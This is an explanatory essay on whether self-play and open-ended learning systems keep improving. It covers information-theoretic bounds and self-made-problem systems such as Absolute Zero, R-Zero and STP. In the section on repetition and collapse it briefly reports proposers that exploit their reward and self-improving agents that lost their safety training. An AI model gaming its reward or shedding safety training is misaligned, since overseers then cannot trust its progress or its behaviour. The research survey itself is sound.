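Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that passes, which they call the insatiable linear bandit. It works like an infinite row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn independently from N(−1, 1), a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. At each step the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise.

Turning on an unknown switch costs 1 on average, and only about 16 percent of switches have a positive value. An agent that knows nothing about a switch should therefore leave it off if it only wants the highest reward at this step. If it knows the value, it can turn the switch on when the value is positive and leave it off otherwise. Its expected reward from that switch is then

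E[max(θ, 0)] = φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 ≈ 0.083

where φ(1) is the height of the standard bell curve at 1, and Φ(−1) is the area under it to the left of −1. Knowing one more switch adds about 0.083 to the expected reward, so it takes about 12 switches to gain one unit. The gain never shrinks, because the switches are independent and there are infinitely many of them.

Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits. About 7.6 bits per unit are enough, because the agent only has to know which values are positive, and since most are negative, this takes about 0.63 bits per switch. The bit-equivalent therefore grows in proportion to the reward, so an agent whose reward rises at a steady rate achieves open-ended learning.

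An agent that considers only the first M switches can't do this. It has 2^M possible actions, so its bit-equivalent can never exceed M bits. With ten switches, its bit-equivalent is at most 10 bits and its expected reward is at most 0.83.

An agent that considers every switch at once does worse. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, draws a random guess at the hidden values from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if the guess were right. The guess for an untried switch is positive about 16 percent of the time, and the agent then turns the switch on, even though it is worth −1 on average. With 1,000 untried switches, the agent would lose about 159 per step. With infinitely many, it would have to turn on infinitely many, which the rules forbid.

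Zhu and Van Roy avoid both problems by letting the number of switches grow. They divide time into epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In each epoch, the agent applies Thompson sampling to a fixed number of switches equal to a small fraction of the epoch's length (but at least one). This leaves it enough steps to learn their values well before the number grows again. Its expected reward and its bit-equivalent both rise roughly in proportion to time. They also prove that no agent can achieve more than linear growth in this environment.

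The constants in their proof allow at most about one switch for every 18,000 steps of an epoch. A faster schedule may well work, but the designer has to supply the schedule because the agent doesn't discover it. Zhu and Van Roy warn that this may make such algorithms fragile in practice.

They also describe a variant with bounded rewards, in which an S-shaped function maps the sum of the values to a number between 0 and 1. Raising the expected reward from 0.9 to 0.99, or from 0.99 to 0.999, increases their lower bound on the bit-equivalent by about 6.6 bits each time. This variant is also open-ended, so the required information can keep growing. But once the agent expects a reward of 0.999, everything it learns afterwards can add at most 0.001.

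The bit-equivalent doesn't separate our two solvers as we might expect. The table solver's answers are coin flips that carry no information about any environment, so they don't help it earn rewards. But a table that recorded which switches in the insatiable bandit were worth turning on would be just what a successful agent needs. Since the switches are independent, a general rule couldn't replace that table.

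The arithmetic solver also gains nothing by this measure. Its answers follow from rules that contain no unknown facts, and mutual information doesn't count the computation needed to apply them. The same goes for a program that learns to solve a puzzle after being given all the rules. Every reward it can reach has a bit-equivalent of zero, even if finding the solution took years of computing.

Zhu and Van Roy restrict their definition to bandits and leave environments with changing states for future work. The definition therefore doesn't apply directly to PowerPlay, where each accepted task changes which tasks can come next. A closed PowerPlay system would probably not qualify even under an extended version, because without outside data it never learns anything about an unknown environment. So the definition doesn't support the claim that self-made tasks alone produce unbounded growth.

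### How much information can a closed program create?

As we saw, rerunning a deterministic PowerPlay that receives no outside data recreates its repertoire, and the same is true of its whole memory. If p is the program, including everything it starts with, the Kolmogorov complexity K of the memory therefore satisfies

K(memory after t steps) ≤ length of p + log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + c

The constant c accounts for the instruction to run p for t steps and print the result, and the double logarithm accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where the number t ends.

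A computer running at a billion steps per second completes about 10^18 steps in 30 years. Writing down that number takes about 60 bits, plus 12 to mark its end. If the program p is 10,000 bits long, the memory after 30 years contains at most about 10,072 bits of information plus the constant, even if it fills many disks. Running p for another 30 years raises the limit by about one bit.

The limit keeps rising, so it doesn't stop growth altogether. It also applies only to the length of the shortest description, not to the time needed to compute the result from that description. For example, the only known way to reach the state after 10^18 steps may be to carry out all of them.

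A short description can also produce something very useful. A program can eventually print a proof of every statement provable from a set of axioms, yet never contain much more information than the axioms, the rules of proof and a step count. A solver that stored the important proofs could quickly answer questions that would otherwise take years.

Outside data raises the limit by up to one bit for each bit received. A fixed photograph, like the one the fovea network explored, adds only a constant amount. A camera that keeps recording can add information forever, and so can a source of true coin flips. The table solver gains one bit per line from its coin flips, while the arithmetic solver gains at most a logarithmic amount. The table solver therefore scores higher on Kolmogorov complexity.

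*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) derives the same kind of upper limit and adds a lower one. If a system never repeats a state, we can find the step number of any state by rerunning the system until that state appears. So the state must contain about as much information as the step number, and its complexity rises and falls with the step number's complexity. At step 2^1000 the state's complexity is low, because "2^1000" is a short description. But most step numbers of that size have no short description, so at most nearby steps the complexity is about 1,000 bits.

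Under the weak definition, a system is open-ended if, from any point in time, it later reaches a state more complex than its current one. A program that prints all bit strings in order passes this test when complexity means Kolmogorov complexity. The strong definition also rules out large drops in complexity. Excluding noise under the strong definition requires a complexity measure that gives random strings a low score.

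### Depth and sophistication

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed **logical depth**, the time needed to compute a string from a description that is close to the shortest possible. A string of coin flips is shallow, because its shortest description is a program that contains the string and just prints it. The string 010101… is also shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. A deep string has a short description but takes a long time to compute from that description or any other of nearly the same length.

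The table solver is shallow. So is the arithmetic solver's code, because a short program can quickly write "repeat the previous operation" as often as needed. But a table that PowerPlay filled with answers from its own search might be deep, if all of its shortest or nearly shortest descriptions involved repeating the search. A very deep result took a lot of computing to produce, but it may still be worthless.

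**Sophistication**, which the computer scientist Moshe Koppel proposed, divides a description into a program that captures the structure and data that fill in the details. In one standard form,

soph_c(x) = the smallest length of p such that p(y) = x and |p| + |y| ≤ K(x) + c

where p must be a program that halts on every input, y is the data, vertical bars stand for length, and c says how far the description may exceed the shortest one. For coin flips, the program only has to print its data, so the sophistication is tiny. It is tiny for 010101… as well.

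Both our solvers also score low. The table solver needs a short program that formats the answers, and the answers count as data. The arithmetic solver's program contains the rule for making the next operation, and its only data is the number of operations.

The same argument applies to PowerPlay. Suppose Variant I runs forever as a deterministic program without outside data. The instruction "run PowerPlay until round i and print the solver", together with the number i, describes the solver after that round. Variant I never repeats a solver, so i can be computed from the solver, and a description of the solver can't be much shorter than the shortest description of i. Most numbers have no description much shorter than their own binary digits, so in most rounds the two-part description is close to the shortest possible. The instruction contains all the structure, and its length is the same in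 every round. The solver's sophistication therefore keeps returning to about the length of the original program, apart from a term that grows no faster than log log i, whichever kind of solver PowerPlay builds.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for environments that can change over time. They call a state adapted if a short program can work out the environment from it. If a system's adapted states show strong open-ended growth in sophistication, then no algorithm can list the times at which these states occur, and any algorithm can identify only finitely many of them. They prove the same for two related measures: coarse sophistication, which replaces the fixed allowance c with a penalty for longer descriptions, and busy beaver depth, which expresses running time through the busy beaver function.

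PowerPlay can't meet this strong standard for the solvers it accepts. It confirms its progress with a time-limited test for every task. These tests always finish, so an algorithm can list each accepted solver and the step at which it appeared.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give an example that does pass. They adapt Gregory Chaitin's model of evolution, in which selection favors programs that output larger numbers. Their version shows strong growth in busy beaver depth, but nobody can run it, because each step would require solving the halting problem.

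A similar limit for Bennett's original measure is only a conjecture, and an algorithm Bennett proposed for generating deep strings poses a difficulty for it. Whether PowerPlay's solvers become ever deeper is therefore still an open question.

Sophistication is also hard to establish for any particular object. Finzi and colleagues point out that, by a theorem of Chaitin's, no formal system can prove that a given string has more sophistication than some constant, which on typical machines is often no more than a few thousand bits. So even if one of PowerPlay's solvers were highly sophisticated, nobody could prove that its sophistication exceeded that constant.

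### Structure for an observer with limited time

Sophistication gives the arithmetic solver so little credit because it allows unlimited time to unpack a description. **Epiplexity**, which Finzi and colleagues introduced, sets a time limit. It considers only models that can generate data and compute probabilities within T steps. Among these it selects the model P that minimizes

length of P + the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with P

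The length of the selected model is the data's epiplexity. The remaining bits are the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to this observer.

Suppose a data set contains a million bits. A simple 1,000-bit model can encode it in 600,000 bits, for a total of 601,000. A more detailed 50,000-bit model can encode it in 500,000, for a total of 550,000. An observer with time to run the detailed model prefers it because the total is smaller, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. For an observer with time to run only the simple model, the epiplexity of the same data is 1,000 bits.

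Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule determines each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They applied each rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

| Rule | Prediction error during training | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
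|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | quickly falls to its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | does not improve | high | low |
| 54 | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits can specify any of them. The three programs are almost the same length and do the same amount of computing, but only rule 54 produces much structure that the models can learn.

Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself, in the same way. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm have short descriptions, but the trained network stores megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. An observer with unlimited time could recreate all of this from the short descriptions, but for anyone else the network contains information that the descriptions don't provide in usable form.

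If we take our two solvers' answers to many questions as the data, epiplexity separates the solvers as we would hope. The table solver's answers have almost no epiplexity, because no model predicts a coin flip better than a guess. For an observer with limited time, the same would be true of answers from PowerPlay's own search if they looked like pseudorandom output.

The arithmetic solver's answers can have much more structure. "Repeat the previous operation" is a short rule, but it is slow to apply. To find the last digit of 7 raised to a 30-digit power by repeated multiplication, an observer would need at least 10^29 steps. A faster model can use the fact that the last digits of the powers of 7 cycle through 7, 9, 3, 1. This shortcut makes the model longer, but it is worth including if the data contain enough such questions. Later operations may need further shortcuts, so an observer with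 limited time can learn more structure than there is in the rule that generated the answers.

Whether this can continue without limit is less clear. Assuming that strong one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's size. They call this a very modest amount, far less than the growth they observe in some natural data. The base-2 logarithm of a million, for example, is only about 20. The proof also doesn't show how to construct data whose epiplexity grows this way.

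Nobody has proved that PowerPlay's solvers gain epiplexity, or that they don't. We could test it by training a new network on the answers of each successive solver, using the same number of answers and the same amount of computation each time. Finzi and colleagues give a rough way to estimate epiplexity, which is to add up how far the prediction error is above its final value at each step of training. If this sum kept rising from one solver to the next, the solvers would be gaining learnable structure that a table of coin flips lacks. But Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't depend on whether the structure is relevant to any task, so a rising sum would not show that the solvers were becoming more useful.

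## Have later systems that write their own problems kept improving?

PowerPlay accepts a task only if the old solver fails it, the modified solver solves it, and every earlier task stays solved. Since 2012, researchers have built other systems that write their own problems, some with far more computing power. None of the systems described here enforces all three conditions, so their results bear on the general idea of self-made problems rather than on PowerPlay.

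### Obstacle courses and conjectures

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and pairs each course with its own agent. As *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) explains, POET makes altered copies of a course only once its agent scores above a minimum, and rejects new courses that are far too easy or far too hard for the current agents. From time to time it tries every agent on every course, and if another agent does better than a course's own, a copy of the better agent replaces it. Wang and colleagues report that POET solved many courses that direct training could not, even when that training led up to the target through a series of easier courses. But the population has a maximum size, so new courses eventually replace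 old ones, and POET doesn't check whether any agent can still complete the courses it has removed.

Enhanced POET, a 2020 successor to POET, measures progress by counting new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any earlier agent and that some agent later solved. This count levelled off for the original POET but was still rising for Enhanced POET when its run ended.

Minimo, the system in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), starts with only the axioms of a field of mathematics. It writes conjectures and tries to prove them, and a program checks each proof. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) explains that Minimo restricts which symbols the conjecturer may write next and uses a tree search to find proofs. Minimo rates a proved conjecture as harder if the current prover was less likely to find its proof, and trains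 the conjecturer to write conjectures that are hard but provable. The latest conjectures would have been harder for an early version of the prover than earlier ones were, but training lasted only five rounds, according to *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025).

### Problems that Python can check

More recent systems start with a language model already trained on a vast amount of human text and train it further on problems that it writes. A proposer writes the problems, and a solver attempts them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a single model in both roles.

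The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the system runs the program to get the output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds 1 turns the input 5 into the output 11. In one kind of task, the solver gets the program and the input and must predict the output. In another, it gets the program and the output and must find an input that produces that output. In the third, it gets a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and must write a program that also gives the right outputs for the hidden half.

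Each task therefore carries its own mechanical test, as in PowerPlay. Before the system accepts a task, it makes sure that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output twice. (A program that returns a coin flip would pass this last check half the time.)

The solver then tries the task several times. If s is the share of successful attempts, the proposer's reward is

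r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts. The proposer gets nothing if all of them fail, because the task may be impossible or far too hard, or if all of them succeed, because the solver has nothing left to learn. If four succeed, the reward is 0.5. Under the formula, the largest reward, 0.875, goes to a task that the solver gets right only once, although Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most.

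The rule almost reverses PowerPlay's first condition, because Absolute Zero gives no reward for a task on which every attempt fails. Its training method makes successful attempts more likely in future, so it can't learn from a task that has none. A task counts as new if the solver can't do it reliably, which Absolute Zero estimates from the success rate over a few attempts instead of demonstrating it. This estimate can mislead, since a task that the solver gets right 95 percent of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of producing a failure in eight attempts, and then it earns a small reward.

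This formula measures only how hard the task is now, though Zhao and colleagues call it a learnability reward and describe it as the improvement they expect from training on the task. A reward for compression progress, by contrast, is given only after the learner has improved. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles its input thoroughly and returns a single bit. The solver can only guess, so it is right about half the time. As in the noisy-TV problem, the proposer keeps being rewarded for something the solver can't learn, and it receives about 0.5 however long training continues.

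Zhao and colleagues used no human-written problems in this training, except one trivial example program to start the process. The table shows the average of each model's coding and mathematics scores on standard tests (B stands for billions of adjustable numbers).

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
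| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |

Most of the gain came in mathematics, although the model practised only on code. The 7B coding model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, and its overall score was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. When the starting model was a version of Llama, however, training on human-selected mathematics problems led to a score of 20.5, slightly higher than training with Absolute Zero.

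On tests similar to the practice tasks, the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the 3B model seemed to level off.

### When the solver marks its own work

Running a program won't check the answer to a mathematics problem written in English. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, rely on agreement instead. They start with two copies of one model, a proposer (which they call the Challenger) and a solver. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the official one. If p is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns

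r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

If all ten answers agree, the reward is 0, and if five agree, it is 1. The share p can never be 0, because the most common answer always matches itself. Even a nonsensical question that gets ten different answers has p = 0.1 and earns 0.2.

The system subtracts a penalty for repetition from this reward. It groups the questions in a batch by how much their wording overlaps, and each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch. If a quarter of the questions are worded nearly alike, each of them loses 0.25, though the final reward can't drop below zero.

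In each round, the proposer trains and then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver then trains for 15 steps to give the official answers to those questions.

Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, giving 12 six times and 15 four times, and the correct answer is 15. The question passes the filter, and the system takes 12 as the official answer and rewards the solver for giving it. After enough training, the solver may answer 12 every time. The system would then treat the question as mastered, even though the solver's accuracy on it has fallen from 40 percent to zero.

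Huang and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen3 model over four rounds. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests.

| Model | Before | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7B | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4B | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

(The main results list the 4B model at 49.93 at step 45, not 49.07.) All three models ended well above where they started, but most of the gain came in the first round, which accounted for 84 percent of the 4B model's improvement up to its peak. Training the proposer helped, since a 4B solver that practised on questions from an untrained proposer reached only about 45.

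The questions got harder. The solver from step 15 answered 59 percent of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47 percent of the third round's. The official answers also became much less accurate. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and treated the answers of GPT-4o, a stronger model, as correct. By this standard, 79 percent of the official answers were right in the first round, 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. A separate check with Google's Gemini gave lower figures of 71, 56 and 49 percent for the same rounds, and 42 percent for the fourth.

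Wrong labels may not be the whole explanation for the falling scores. The 4B model's score rose in its third round, even though 49 percent of its labels were right by Gemini's count. The 0.6B model's score slipped in its second round, when 53 percent of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also makes a model's output less varied and amplifies its biases.

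They also tried using one model for both roles, as Absolute Zero does. Its score peaked at 47.31 in the first round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth, and its labels were less accurate throughout. They suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it has written itself. Absolute Zero gets its answers by running the program, so such overconfidence can't corrupt them.

### A theorem prover with an outside checker

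STP, the system that Dong and Ma built, proves theorems in Lean or Isabelle, two programs that check proofs. Unlike Absolute Zero and R-Zero, it starts with a large set of human problems, the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook. The usual way to train on such a set is expert iteration, which attempts the statements repeatedly and trains on the correct proofs. Expert iteration stalls once the easy statements have been proved. At one point in the Isabelle experiment, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements succeeded.

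STP adds a proposer, called the conjecturer, which receives a theorem that the system has already proved and a lemma from the proof, and writes a related conjecture. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture, and the checker accepts or rejects each attempt. STP trains the conjecturer only on conjectures that the prover proved in one to eight of the 32 attempts, a pass rate that Dong and Ma write as (0, 1/4].

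This test misses many hard but provable conjectures. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the prover has about a 27 percent chance of finding a proof in 32 attempts. If it finds none, STP treats the conjecture like a false one.

STP also requires each conjecture's proof to use the lemma that the conjecturer received. It drops the 20% of conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to the length of their statements, because long, cluttered statements can be artificially hard. It then gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements on the human list. Dong and Ma warn that without this step, the conjecturer might end up producing conjectures on a single topic.

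Some conjectures generalize a known theorem. The conjecturer turned the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 into the conjecture that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. Other conjectures add little. The conjecturer used a theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1 to produce the conjecture that the remainder of this division is at most 1, although the theorem already implies that the remainder is 0. PowerPlay would also accept this second conjecture if the old prover happened to fail on it.

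Dong and Ma ran their system for 48 rounds in Lean, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. By the end it had proved 28.5 percent of LeanWorkbook, compared with a previous best of 13.2 percent by expert iteration. This figure counts every statement proved at any time during training, so it can't fall, even if the prover can no longer prove some of them. It can also rise without any learning. If a prover that never changes has a 0.1 percent chance of proving a given statement on each attempt, its chance of proving it at least once is 3 percent after one round of 32 attempts and 79 percent after 48 rounds.

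Two comparisons are therefore more informative than the total. The count rose faster with STP than with repeated sampling or expert iteration. On miniF2F, a separate test of school-level problems, the final model proved 65.0 percent of the problems with 3,200 attempts each, up from 53.3 percent for the starting model. In a longer Isabelle experiment of 58 rounds, miniF2F scores also rose gradually, although Dong and Ma measured them only about once every 68 million proofs.

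Dong and Ma want an algorithm that can improve indefinitely without more data, but STP as they describe it still depends on the human list of statements. In each round it attempts no more conjectures than there are statements still unproved, so it would attempt none if it had proved the whole list, though that point is far away. They examined 20 unproved statements by hand, found only 7 provable, and estimated from this that the best possible score on LeanWorkbook is between 38.7 and 68.5 percent.

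### Do the solvers keep their old skills?

Absolute Zero, R-Zero and STP all keep an update even if it destroys an old skill. Absolute Zero stores every valid task, including those that earned no reward, but uses them only as examples for the proposer and to fill gaps in a training batch. STP comes closest to protecting old skills. Its prover normally trains on proofs from the last three rounds. Dong and Ma found that it may forget what it learned before that, so they periodically retrain the starting model on all the correct proofs so far. This makes old skills likely to survive, but no test confirms that they do.

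There are signs of small losses. After training with Absolute Zero, the general-purpose 7B Qwen model improved on average, but its score on one coding test fell from 73.2 to 71.3, a difference of about three of the test's 164 problems. The project page for *R-Zero* gives round-by-round scores from an earlier version of the paper. In the third round, the 4B model's mathematics average rose, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, fell from 53.75 to 51.53. The later version gives 55.47 for the same round, so the loss may be an artefact of how the researchers ran the test.

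Huang and colleagues made a measurement similar to PowerPlay's check of the repertoire. They gave 200 questions from the first round to the solvers from steps 15, 30 and 45, which answered 59, 57 and 61 percent correctly. Differences this small could be chance, so there is no sign of general forgetting over three rounds. But the solver could still have forgotten how to answer some questions. For example, the rise from 118 correct answers at step 15 to 122 at step 45 could combine 20 gains with 16 losses. PowerPlay's Variant I would reject that solver if the repertoire included any of the 16 lost questions.

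### Repetition and collapse

R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only wording, and only within one batch, so the proposer can reword the same kind of problem, or repeat it in the next batch, without losing any reward. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that proposers of this type stop producing new kinds of problem early in training, about when the solver's scores level off, and that standard measures of diversity don't detect this. The paper suggests that, unlike in chess, where the rules determine who has won, nothing outside the two models confirms that a question is hard, so the proposer can earn its reward without learning what makes a question difficult.

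A proof checker doesn't prevent repetition either. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP tends to concentrate its conjectures on certain topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and that its training can be unstable because the data keep changing.

Several papers try to explain why such systems stall. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that they level off or collapse after a few rounds unless the data they generate contain more and more learnable information. How much a model can learn from the data depends on its capacity as well as the data, much as epiplexity depends on the observer's computing time. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites one study that attributes the plateau of long runs to proposers that exploit their reward, and another in which an isolated society of self-improving agents gradually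 lost its safety training.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Survive or Collapse*. They separated the gate, which determines which problems enter the training data, from the reward, which determines what the model learns from those problems. With a strict gate, training stayed stable under every reward they tried, even one based only on whether the solver's answers agreed with each other, but none of those rewards kept training stable without the gate.

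The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the default outcome when either the gate or the reward fails. Pu and colleagues found that the gate mattered more, since a poor reward did not cause collapse when the gate was strict.

They also found that when the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, training collapsed faster if the proposer had access to the correct answers. They attribute this to the clean, well-formed problems such a proposer supplies, on which a solver can most quickly learn to agree with itself, whether or not it is right. So making one part of the system more accurate doesn't help if another part can still reward errors.

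Their result supports PowerPlay's strict check on new tasks. R-Zero's filter is much weaker because it is based only on agreement, but when Huang and colleagues removed it, the 4B model's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.15 to 26.69, barely above the 26.34 it had before training. A strict check can keep training stable by excluding bad problems, but it doesn't guarantee that the proposer will find good ones or that the system will keep improving.

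Other successors extend the approach beyond problems with easily checked answers. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer writes questions that the solver must research with a search engine, and it receives less reward for easy questions as the solver improves. The search engine gives both models facts they did not produce, which removes one limit on a closed program. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver. A judge can score answers that no program can check, but like a majority vote, it can be consistently wrong.

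### Schaul's conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks what a closed system, one that takes in no new information from outside, needs in order to keep improving. He considers an agent whose outputs become its later inputs, like a circle of philosophers who debate for thousands of years without leaving the room. An outside observer judges whether the agent is improving but can't share that judgment with it.

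He gives three conditions:

- **Feedback:** the system's internal rewards must match what the observer cares about, and must go on matching it as the agent changes.
- **Coverage:** the agent must keep producing data varied enough to cover everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** the agent must have enough memory and computing power.

Schaul regards scale as a temporary obstacle. He argues, without proof, that if the feedback and coverage conditions hold, only the available resources limit how far the agent can improve. The limit on how much information a closed program can create doesn't rule this out.

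In his own example, a system with a proof checker, a collection of conjectures and a growing store of lemmas works until it proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. STP, published three months later, is close to this design. The main difference is that STP rewards its conjecturer for problems at the edge of the prover's ability, not for lemmas that help prove something else.

The later results fit the first condition well. R-Zero's internal reward is agreement, while the observer cares about correct answers, and agreement matched correctness less often as the questions got harder. Systems with an outside checker did not have this problem, and their published runs show no comparable fall. But they differ from R-Zero in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the checker made the difference. Pu and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied the gate and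 the reward separately. They also found that accurate feedback for the proposer can speed up collapse if the solver's feedback is unreliable. Schaul's condition concerns feedback in general and doesn't distinguish between the two.

Huang and colleagues found that removing the penalty for repetition lowered the 4B model's mathematics average from 49.07 to 45.76. The reports of early stagnation also suggest that systems need varied problems to keep improving. No system has a reliable method for keeping its problems varied, and STP's method depends on a list that people wrote.

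The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models gained more in Absolute Zero. In R-Zero they peaked later but still declined, as we would expect from Schaul's argument if feedback was the real problem. All these models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

Schaul proposes that a system should play many narrow games, each with its own reliable scoring rule, instead of relying on one general judge. A further critic would decide which games are worth playing, possibly after seeing their effects. Absolute Zero's three kinds of coding task are a very small example, but people chose all three. A system that invented its own games would still need a critic that satisfies the feedback condition to judge them.

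There is also little theory about whether such systems will keep improving. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* points out that most theorems about self-play concern opponents in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. A conjecturer and a prover have different roles and cooperate, so those theorems don't show whether training them will keep expanding what the system can prove.

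### What the curves show

No finite run can show that improvement would continue forever, and even a short-term forecast can be wrong. R-Zero's 4B model gained 0.38 points in its second round and 0.63 in its third, which might have suggested that progress was speeding up, but it lost 2.55 points in the fourth. Huang and colleagues' results for an 8B model end after the third round with the score still rising, so we can't tell whether it would have fallen too.

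The table compares the systems with PowerPlay's three conditions and lists the main evidence on whether each kept improving.

| System | Must the old solver fail? | Must the updated solver pass? | What protects old skills? | What the measurements show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPlay, Variant I | Yes, within the task's limits | Yes | A test or proof covering every earlier task | 67 new action sequences in eight hours in a closely related version, with no data on the pace |
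| POET | No, but the course must not be too easy or too hard | No | Nothing, once a course leaves the population | It solved courses that direct training could not, but new solved courses eventually levelled off |
| Minimo | No, but conjectures with unlikely proofs count for more | No | No test of old proofs | Conjectures got harder over five rounds |
| Absolute Zero | No, but the proposer earns a reward only if some attempts fail and some succeed | No | Some reuse of old tasks | The 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps, while the 3B model levelled off |
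| R-Zero | No, but only three to seven of ten answers may agree | No | No test of old questions | The 4B model improved for three rounds and got worse in the fourth |
| STP | At least 24 of 32 attempts must fail, and at least one must succeed, before a conjecture can train the conjecturer | No | Periodic retraining on old proofs | It stayed ahead of expert iteration over 48 rounds in Lean, and test scores rose during 58 rounds in Isabelle |
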